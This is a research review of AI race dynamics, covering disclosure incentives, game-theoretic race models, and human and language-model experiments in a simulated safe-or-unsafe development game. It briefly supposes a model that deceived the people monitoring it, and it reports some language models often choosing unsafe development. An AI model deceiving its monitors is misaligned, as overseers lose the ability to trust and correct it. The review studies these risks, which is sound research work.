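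Anton and Yao did not test their model against data, but it fits AI research quite well. A training method is a process, and they point out that it is especially hard to detect when someone else uses your process. If their model is right, developers will readily publish small improvements and hide large ones, whether or not the race is close. A method that let AI systems speed up their own development would be among the most valuable to hide.

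### What company scientists publish

Firms also disclose research in scientific papers, which give them no legal protection. Competition can still encourage them to publish if a paper helps to sell a product. Polidoro and Theeke (2012), in *Getting Competition Down to a Science*, proposed that when scientific articles about competing drugs appear, a pharmaceutical firm feels pressure to publish on its own drug so that doctors do not see the competing drugs as substitutes. They note that the American drug regulator and the medical community assess the industry's products. The drug market therefore meets some of the conditions for unravelling, since the audience expects evidence and knows how to judge it. Buyers of AI systems have less information to judge them by.

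Firms seem less willing to produce papers that help their competitors. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, examined about 800,000 publications by American public companies from 1980 to 2015. Their main sample had 3,807 firms. They counted citations to each firm's papers in its own patents and in its competitors' patents. Firms published more when they used the science in their own inventions, and less when competitors used it. A firm's published research also added less to its market value when competitors used it.

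Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. A firm may also publish less either because it is hiding its results or because it has stopped doing the research. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* found that company scientists published less between 1980 and 2006, and judged that changes in publishing habits were probably not the main reason. If that also applies here, competitors' use of research may have reduced how much research firms did more than how much they disclosed. This matters for AI safety because a law can only make a company publish studies it has actually done.

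### Failures

Glaeser and Landsman cite several studies in which competition encouraged firms to reveal bad news, because the news made their market look unattractive to newcomers. By this reasoning, an AI developer might be happy for potential competitors to hear that training costs are rising faster than revenue. It would be much less willing to reveal that its own model had deceived the people monitoring it, since customers could then switch to a competitor.

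Firms have a different reason to keep quiet about research that leads nowhere. Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu studied in 2016 whether firms would disclose dead ends to their competitors. If a developer finds that a promising method doesn't work and says nothing, its rivals may waste months on it, and in a close race those months could decide who leads.

When a developer keeps a failed method secret, rivals may waste money trying it themselves. Secrecy is worse when the method works but makes a system dangerous in a way that is hard to notice. A rival that hasn't heard about the danger may build the same fault into its own system, and the resulting accident might harm everyone, including the developer that kept quiet. Developers therefore share an interest in reporting dangerous failures, though each also has a private interest in avoiding the embarrassment.

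### What states reveal about their weapons

States face a similar choice about whether to reveal secret weapons, although they don't have customers to attract. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, a doomsday machine fails to deter an attack because its owners haven't yet told anyone about it. Green and Long (2017) refer to the film in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, an article on secret capabilities and deterrence.

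In their later article *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long describe a trade-off in peacetime competition. If a state reveals a secret capability, its adversary may find a way to counter it. If the state conceals it, the adversary does not know the real balance of power, so the capability brings no political advantage. Most earlier writers thought states had little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal them when they can duplicate the capability and when they doubt the adversary can respond effectively. Duplication presumably matters because a state with another way to do the same job loses less if the adversary counters the first.

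AI could make it easier for states to meet both conditions. A government that publishes a list of flaws in an adversary's software can no longer exploit those flaws once the adversary repairs them. But if it has an AI system that finds new flaws faster than the adversary can repair them, it can announce the system without giving up much. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken stresses that governments also choose how and when to reveal a capability, and how long to conceal it.

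Another reason for a state to be cautious about revealing a lead is the risk that the technology will spread, which Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Correspondence*, an exchange about Green and Long's article. A state might also provoke an attack by revealing that it is about to gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect a country in that position to face sabotage and perhaps military strikes from rivals who fear being left behind. A state might therefore advertise a modest lead but would have good reason to hide an enormous one until it was ready to use it.

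### Does racing breed secrecy?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so make a robust public debate about the risks harder. They make this claim in one sentence, with no data of their own. They cite two earlier papers, including *Against racing to AGI*, which two of the three wrote.

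The reason, according to that earlier paper, is that developers in a race want to stop competitors from copying important research ideas. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this conflicts with what society needs in order to adapt to AI. Democracies are slow to pass laws, and the public cannot discuss or oversee work it knows nothing about.

Evidence from other industries supports the claim that competition makes firms more secretive about research ideas. Firms published patents later when they had more competition for discoveries, and published fewer papers when competitors used their science. But the public can debate AI risk without the details of a training method, and has more need to know what systems can do, how developers have tested them and what has gone wrong. Wanting to protect ideas explains secrecy about those things only if disclosing them would also reveal the ideas. Disclosure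 sometimes does reveal them, as Charnock and colleagues showed with computing power.

These papers also use "racing" to mean something other than a close race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it for trying to build AGI first at the expense of reducing its risks. A developer with a year's lead can race in this sense, and two developers that are nearly level can agree not to. So even if racing does cause secrecy, a large lead would bring openness only if the leader felt safe enough to stop racing.

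The claim that a full race would produce secrecy is also hard to test on the current rivalry between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, which is partly why they doubt that the two countries are really in a race to superintelligence. If limited secrecy is a sign that a full race hasn't started, it cannot also be evidence against the claim.

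The effect of competition depends heavily on the kind of information:

| Information | Which way competition pushes | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | Towards disclosure when developers compete for customers. Towards secrecy when the news would show rivals that an approach works, or help an adversary prepare a counter. | Moderate. Glaeser and Landsman's tariff test is strong evidence about competition for customers, but it concerns inventions that patents protect. |
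| **Methods** | Mostly towards secrecy, especially for large advances. A developer may still publish to slow a follower down. | Moderate. Anton and Yao's model agrees with the correlations that Glaeser and Landsman and Arora and colleagues found, but none of this comes from AI companies. |
| **Safety evidence** | Towards disclosure if buyers care about it, can check it and know it exists. Otherwise a developer with poor results can keep quiet. | Weak. The unravelling result is sound, but AI often fails to meet its conditions. Drug companies' papers are the nearest comparison. |
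| **Failures** | Mostly towards secrecy, if the failure would put off customers or save rivals time. Towards disclosure if it would discourage newcomers. | Weak. It rests on reasoning and on studies of business news, which differs from news of dangerous faults. |

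## Why might a close race make AI less safe?

A close race may make AI less safe, even if it tells the public more about AI. Safety work takes time, and a developer with a rival just behind it has little time to spare. If one developer skips a month of testing to get ahead, the other may do the same, and then both have tested less without gaining on each other. This is usually called a race to the bottom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as a collective action problem in which all the companies invest less in safety than they would like and keep similar positions in the race.

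Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The economics paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites it for showing that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

### How the lead sets the level of safety

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.7 therefore lowers its score by 0.7 and, if it wins, still has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

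A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum *μ* sets how much capability matters compared with caution. Dropping every precaution gains a team only one point. If *μ* is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by 3.3 points on average, so dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. If *μ* is 0.1, they differ by about 0.03 points, so dropping precautions nearly always determines who wins.

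Now let every team know every other team's capability, and let the leader be ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by choosing a safety slightly below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the rival, because that is the chance that its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival therefore holds back if

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

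The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Halving the enmity does as much good as doubling the lead.

In the model, a race to the bottom can also hurt everyone in it. In the third row of the table, if both teams start with complete safety, the leader will win, which is worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the rival. But the rival can do better by cutting its safety to 0.79 and winning. The leader responds by cutting its own to 0.98, the rival goes down to 0.77, and so on. The cuts stop when the leader reaches 0.4. To win, the rival would then have to go below 0.2, which would make winning worth less to it than the 0.4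 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by letting the leader win. The leader still wins, as it would have at the start, but the chance of disaster has risen from 0 to 60%, so the outcome is now worth only 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the rival.

Both teams would gain from a promise to stay completely safe, but the rival would gain even more by breaking it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

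The leader in this model uses its whole lead for safety because it gains nothing from winning by a larger margin. A real company might prefer to use its lead to make profits or get further ahead, so the model shows only what a lead makes possible.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose the same level of safety. Starting from complete safety, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point, which adds 0.005 to its expected payoff. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins now carries an extra 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team gains nothing by cutting safety, so both teams stay completely safe and the chance of disaster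 is 0. In general, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team knows it will probably lose, so it has less to lose by taking risks. In this example, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2, and a team with a capability of 2 chooses complete safety. The stronger team still wins, and the chance of disaster, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities, is 1/3.

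If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 5/12. The winner is now careless when its rival is close, rather than when it is weak itself. If two strong teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8 and each knows only its own, the winner chooses a safety of 0.95 and the chance of disaster is 5%. If they know how close they are, the winner chooses 0.1 and the chance is 90%. Knowledge helps when a team with 0.8 faces a team with 0, because the chance of disaster falls from 60% if each knows only its own capability to 20% if both know that the lead is large. Close pairs of strong teams are common enough that public knowledge makes disaster slightly more likely on average.

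This order can change. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster when all capabilities are public and 56% when each team knows only its own. The chance is never higher than in either of these cases when no team knows any capabilities, including its own.

In the model, the size of the lead affects the winner's safety only when the teams know it, so the model is an argument against a close race only if the teams can see that it is close. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams were near complete ignorance, since organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that publish benchmark scores for each new model are closer to the model's public-information case, although part of the gap between them remains hidden.

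Wrongly believing that a race is close can reduce safety as much as a close race does. If *e* = 1 and a leader that is 0.8 ahead thinks it is only 0.2 ahead, it will choose a safety level of 0.2. Han and co-authors have warned that belief in an AI race, accurate or not, may lead developers to cut corners.

### More teams

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 as before, the chances of disaster are:

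| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| All capabilities | 42% | 67% |

When teams have no information, each of five teams would win only a fifth of the time without cutting corners, so each has less to lose by cutting them than it would in a two-team race. When everything is public, the top two of five teams are usually closer together than the teams in a two-team race, with an average gap of 0.33 rather than 0.67.

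As an exception, having more teams can lower the chance of disaster when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than caution. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the chance is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result about the number of firms using a different model. In its model, firms divide scarce resources, such as chips or staff, between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, which makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives. Above a certain market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

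### How far the assumptions hold

In the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues made their advice conditional on the results holding in more realistic models. Several of their assumptions strongly affect those results.

**The highest score always wins** in Armstrong and colleagues' model, however small the lead, so a small cut in safety can decide the race. If luck also played a part, and a small lead only raised a team's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, cutting corners would gain much less. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when small differences in performance have a large effect on who wins. Armstrong and colleagues' model is therefore an extreme case.

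The most capable team also wins every time when capabilities are public. A laggard's only influence is to make the leader less careful.

**The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster.** This fits a danger that arrives with the first very powerful system, but not accidents during testing, like the break-in at Hugging Face, which could also happen to a developer in third place. If losers can cause disasters too, extra teams add more danger than they do in the model, and a leader cannot keep everyone safe just by being careful.

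**Safety work doesn't always slow a team down.** A commenter under *ai arms race*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that teams need at least some safety for their systems to work well in the real world. This is true of safety work that prevents faults customers notice, such as a model deleting their files, and competition should make those faults rarer. A race to the bottom is much more likely in safety work that customers have little reason to pay for, such as tests of unreleased models.

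**A worse disaster makes teams more careful.** This follows from how the model defines enmity, *e*. If a team values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 50 and a disaster at 0, *e* is 0.5. If the disaster is instead worth −900, the gap between the best and worst outcomes grows to 1,000 points, and losing to the rival accounts for only 50 of them. *e* then falls to 0.05, and a lead of 0.05 is enough for complete safety.

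*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe that harms everyone appears in every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when each player decides whether to wait or deploy, and they race however bad the catastrophe would be. The disagreement is probably about whether holding back helps. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that holds back lets a more careful team win, but a developer has no such reason to wait if it expects its rival to take the same gamble soon.

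**Teams move once**, so they cannot watch a rival, respond to it or catch up. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that this leaves out questions about what firms can observe and how they might coordinate over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) does address these questions. In its model, two firms that are exactly level both pause if their systems are only a little beyond what is safe, and both race if their systems are far beyond it.

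### A laggard that gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, changes two of these assumptions. In it, either side can cause a disaster, and the side that is behind can still win.

In the model, two states are developing a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and sometimes moves up a level. In each period, it decides whether to use the technology or wait to understand it better. The most powerful version a state can build is also the one it understands least, so using it carries a high risk of a disaster that harms both states. A version one level below is safer. At the third level of knowledge, a state can use the technology without any risk.

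In one numerical example, each attempt to use the most powerful available version has an 11% risk of disaster, and each attempt to use the version one level below has a 1% risk. A laggard at level 1 can use only the level 1 version, at an 11% risk. If it catches up with a leader at level 2, it can use the level 1 version at a 1% risk. Catching up may therefore make the laggard less dangerous.

Whether the laggard gambles before then depends on how much it would mind losing. Suppose it expects to lose if it waits, and an attempt has a 10% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. Suppose also that a disaster would do it 100 units of harm. If losing would do it 90 units, the chance of winning lowers its expected harm by 10% × 90 = 9, while the chance of disaster raises it by 11% × (100 − 90) = 1.1, so it gambles. If losing would do it only 30 units, the chance of winning lowers its expected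 harm by 3, while the chance of disaster raises it by 7.7, so it waits.

Stafford and colleagues found that a tie is safer than a gap when enmity is high and the laggard has a good enough chance of winning with its weaker technology. With a gap, the laggard then takes more risks, and the leader may too, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance even if it cuts corners, the laggard waits and a gap is safer than a tie. When enmity is lowest, neither side takes any risk. With three racers and intermediate conditions, the safest arrangement can be two tied leaders and one laggard.

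This contradicts Armstrong and colleagues less than it may seem to. If a laggard has a fair chance of winning by a gamble, the front-runner cannot safely delay, so its lead is not really large. Stafford and colleagues also found that risk is often lowest when the laggard is too far behind to have much chance of winning. The dangerous case is a middling lead, where the laggard is desperate but can still win. A laggard that starts far behind may have to pass through that stage to draw level, so trying to make a race closer could raise the risk before lowering it.

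When a race had more than one equilibrium, Stafford and colleagues chose the one with the lowest risk, so these results describe the least dangerous way each race could go. At each of the three levels of knowledge, they also compared only an exact tie with a clear gap. They warn against using the model to justify helping a laggard catch up, and think it may be better to reduce enmity, which never raises the risk in their model.

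They also found that safety research can backfire. In an example with low enmity, both states always use their most powerful technology if each attempt has less than about a 17% risk of disaster. If the risk is above about 20%, neither state uses the technology while one is ahead. Research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to use technology that the higher risk had deterred them from using. A leader that spends its time on safety and shares half-finished results might have this effect on a rival, though further improvements below 17% would reduce the danger.

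### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran an experiment in which pairs of people recruited online raced as rival technology companies. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished.

In each round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If only one participant chose Unsafe, that participant earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but it could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. Only the winner faced this risk, which rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum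 of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. In a 10% group that the researchers added later, participants chose it 64% of the time. That group's difference from each of the others was small to moderate, about a third of a standard deviation.

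The size of the risk may have mattered so little because, under the game's rules, a tiny lead decides the race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Over nine rounds, the average length of a race, two people who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that person would finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. Even in the harshest group, that person's risk of a setback would be only 90% × 1/9 = 10%, and their expected earnings would be about 99 points.

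The strongest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that participants copied each other. This looks like a small-scale race to the bottom, because an opponent's Unsafe choice made a participant who had just chosen Safe more likely to switch to Unsafe in the next round. In the fullest version of the main analysis, it raised the odds of switching by a factor of about 1.8, enough to turn a 50% chance into 65%.

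The finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both participants had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, so people who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant (estimate −0.296, p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. After a participant's own Unsafe choice, the estimates pointed the other way, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a separate analysis planned in advance, the effects of the opponent's choice and of race position both narrowly missed significance.

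If falling behind does make people take risks, the result fits Stafford and colleagues' desperate laggard better than Armstrong and colleagues' nervous leader. It is also mixed evidence on whether close races are more dangerous, because a larger lead would make the leader calmer but the laggard more reckless.

The experiment cannot show that competition itself makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. The setbacks harmed only the winner, whereas the disasters that worry AI researchers would harm everyone. The players had a few pounds at stake, knew exactly how far ahead or behind they were, and had no regulators, customers or colleagues to answer to. Their positions in the race depended on their earlier choices rather than random assignment, so temperament could explain both their positions and what they did next.

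### Language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han are also among the researchers who gave the game to language models. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with the records of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, the shares of Unsafe choices ranged widely:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
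| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. People varied widely in how they played, while most models played in one or two fixed ways. The models also responded differently to risk. As the maximum risk rose from 10% to 90%, Gemini-3-Flash's share of Unsafe choices fell from 100% to 54%, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15%.

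Pham and colleagues tested how a player's position in the race affected its choices in games with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, which matches the finding about people. When the instructions described the company's executive as keen on risk, leaders chose Unsafe more often (63%) than players in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect this is because a player that often chooses Unsafe tends to become the leader. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

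Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, although Armstrong and colleagues' model might suggest they would. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. This is a poor test of their model, though, because larger groups also had different payoffs and longer instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of AI model, risk and group size.

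It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. The seven models in the main comparison may do better.

The description of the executive's attitude to risk affected the models' choices much more than race position did. Pham and colleagues varied this description for five of their seven models, and moving from the most cautious version to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. By contrast, people's own attitude to risk, measured before they played, had almost no relation to their choices. A researcher using language models to simulate rival AI companies could make the race safe or reckless by changing a sentence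 in the instructions.

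## What changes when rivals can see each other's progress?

When a company tells the public what its best system can do, its rivals find out too. The news may change how hard they race, how quickly they catch up, and what they can agree on.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, letting every team see the others' capabilities can raise the chance of disaster, because strong teams learn that they are nearly level. Researchers call this an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from people knowing true information. But the model does not include luck, which matters a great deal.

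### When luck plays a part

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of the model, with two rival states as the teams, but made a higher score raise a state's chance of winning instead of guaranteeing victory. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)), where *e* is about 2.718 and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a score advantage of 0.1 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 2 and 99% of the time when *m* is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

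Luck makes cutting corners less attractive. Suppose two level states both have a safety of 0.5, and each thinks its rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Each wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of those wins, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one state cuts its safety to 0.4 and *m* is 2, its chance of winning rises to only 0.55, and its payoff falls to 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22. If *m* is 50, its chance of winning rises to 0.99, and its payoff rises to 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.40.

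Solving the model for states with this much enmity, when both know how far apart they are, gives these chances of disaster:

| Lead | Much luck (*m* = 2) | Some luck (*m* = 5) | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 47% | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 0% |

In the last two columns, rivals compete harder when they learn that they are level and less when they learn that they are far apart. When luck matters a lot, level rivals take every precaution. The 8% comes entirely from the rival that is behind, which cuts corners to improve its chances and sometimes wins.

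Emery-Xu and colleagues compared this public knowledge with a race in which each state knows only its own capability. In their main example, enmity is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44. Public knowledge is more dangerous only if *m* is above about 6, where a state with a score advantage of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, unless luck matters so much that nobody cuts corners, in which case it makes no difference.

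When states can see each other's progress, most of the danger comes from closely matched rivals, who become much more careful as luck plays a larger role in who wins. When progress is secret, a weak state cannot tell whether it is hopelessly behind, so it keeps taking risks, and a larger role for luck lets it win more often.

Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public knowledge therefore applies mainly to decisive races, in which a small advantage almost settles who wins. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the same research, suggested that an AI race is more decisive if developers can reach advanced AI by adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if nobody knows which algorithms will work.

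Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race had become more decisive by then, and that the Americans put less weight on safety as a result. If AI follows the same course, an announcement could be dangerous near the end of the race even if it would have been harmless early in it.

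In the model, decisiveness is fixed and known to everyone, but an announcement could raise it. When a company shows that a new approach works, its rivals are less unsure about what to try and may become convinced that the finish is near. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger in this way, even if the hype is wrong.

One version of the model also lets the losing state cause disasters, for example by testing an unsafe system before the race ends. Suppose the winner's precautions count for 70% of overall safety and the loser's for 30%. If enmity is at its maximum and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, states that would have chosen a safety level of 0.8 now choose 0.56. A given precaution still slows a state down just as much, but it does less to make that state's own victory safe. Risk also rose in the other information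 scenarios when safety depended on both states.

In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against relying too much on any one model, including theirs. They note that leading AI labs regularly published their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict. This could be luck, or the labs may have believed that the decisive stage of the race was still years away.

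### A leader that doesn't know it leads

Secrecy can keep a large lead from making a developer more careful. If every developer hides its progress, the leader cannot know that it leads and may be afraid to slow down.

Suppose a company wants four months for extra testing and thinks its nearest rival is equally likely to be two, six or ten months behind. If it delays, it has a one-in-three chance of being overtaken, and it might decide not to risk this. If the rival disclosed that it was six or ten months behind, the company could do the testing and keep its lead. If the rival disclosed that it was two months behind, the company would learn that the delay would let the rival overtake it, and it might race harder than before.

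A leader would do best if it could see its rivals' progress while they could not see its own. It might manage this if its rivals sold their best systems or if it had good spies. But companies at the frontier have an incentive to keep their best systems for internal use, and when rivals do this, the leader has to guess how far those systems are ahead of the ones they release.

The United States once overestimated the Soviet Union's missile force. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this belief led the United States into a rapid and risky build-up. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

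The episode is imperfect evidence for openness. Silence was only part of the problem, because Khrushchev had also made a false claim in public. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it had discovered its mistake, so fear of being behind cannot explain most of the build-up. Still, the episode shows that the side that is ahead can race because it believes it is losing, and that a disclosure nobody can check may be worse than none.

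Accurate information can speed up a race too. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the United States had underestimated Soviet progress and done little to hurry its own programme. After the launch it made the programme a priority, and it put up a satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as their example of public information making a close race more intense. They chose these cases to illustrate their model, so we cannot infer from them how often each effect occurs.

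### Sharing methods and sharing results

Disclosure can also shorten the lead, and how much depends on what the leader reveals. A rival can copy published code, but if it sees only a benchmark score, it still has to work out how the leader achieved it.

Suppose a developer is ten months ahead, and four of those months come from a better training method. If it publishes the method and its rival takes a month to adopt it, the lead falls to seven months. Publishing only a benchmark score would not shorten the lead directly, but news of success might encourage the rival to try something similar, as Angenendt and Ganglmair's model suggests.

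Bostrom worried that shared methods would let more developers reach the frontier, as well as shorten the lead. If each developer independently had a 10% chance of being willing to proceed without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one was willing would be 19% with two developers and 65% with ten. Developers that used the same published code might also build the same fault into their systems. Having many AI systems would then give less protection than it seems to, because they could all fail in the same way.

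Sharing methods also has advantages for safety. Bostrom suggested that outsiders might help more with safety than with capability, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. They can see when a system fails to write a program, but may not notice a safety fault. Outside researchers may also care more about the public good than the developer's staff do, though the reverse could be true at an unusually public-spirited company.

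But he expected researchers to share much of their safety work anyway, so general openness could speed up capability research more than safety research, leaving less time to solve the problem of control. This is a reason to share safety techniques specifically, and to let outsiders study a system without giving them everything they need to build it.

Disclosing capabilities gives governments and the public time to prepare, and better forecasts of the risks could attract money and researchers to safety work. Governments could also use the disclosures to judge when to take over a leading AI project. Publishing code tends to discourage nationalisation, because it spreads the ability to build AI among so many groups and countries that no single project is worth seizing.

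Bostrom thought these benefits of foresight did not require technical details. This is a good reason to disclose capabilities before methods, though he thought disclosing capabilities might also intensify the race.

Developers may do best to share methods early. Bostrom reasoned that if dangerous AI is still far off, rivals will learn today's methods before the final stage anyway, so publishing them would barely reduce a future leader's advantage. A developer could publish at first and stop later, but if it keeps that option, it cannot convince others that it will share the final result. A credible promise to share it could give rivals less reason to cut corners, because they would expect to benefit from each other's success. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this corresponds to lower enmity.

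Rivals may get a developer's methods even if the developer doesn't publish them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players acted as governments and technology companies competing to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Theft of model weights or secret algorithms was one of the most common events. Several teams often reached the most powerful kind of AI at the same time, so few secrets gave any team a lasting lead.

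In the games, an unexpected crisis could change the course of AI development, and governments tended to react slowly, after events had already happened. The facilitators concluded from the games that unless states and the public regulated the pace of development or invested in anticipating it, they would keep struggling with the effects of the last generation of AI while developers worked on the next. A company could therefore lose its secrets to a rival while voters still knew little about them.

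These findings come from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators, who relied on memory. The game is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules may encourage the behaviour the facilitators noticed. The findings are better evidence that these events are easy to imagine than that they are likely.

### What a leader can offer a laggard

The case for sharing methods changes if the leader gets something in return. Stafford and Trager modelled such a pact, in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology in exchange for other discoveries. In their model, progress depends partly on chance, and each side can respond over time to what the other does.

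When rivals can see each other's progress, the gap between them determines whether they can make a deal. If being first to transformative AI is very valuable, and smaller advances along the way are also valuable, a deal can work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is very far behind poses no threat, so the leader has no reason to offer it anything. A laggard that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to drop out. When the smaller advances are worth less, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out of the race if the gap is large enough.

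Stafford and Trager found that having the leader pay the laggard to stop can fail in cases where sharing works. Suppose the leader is three years ahead and promises an annual payment. While the laggard is stopped, the gap grows to four years, then five, until the laggard can no longer catch up. The leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. A single large payment doesn't help either, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

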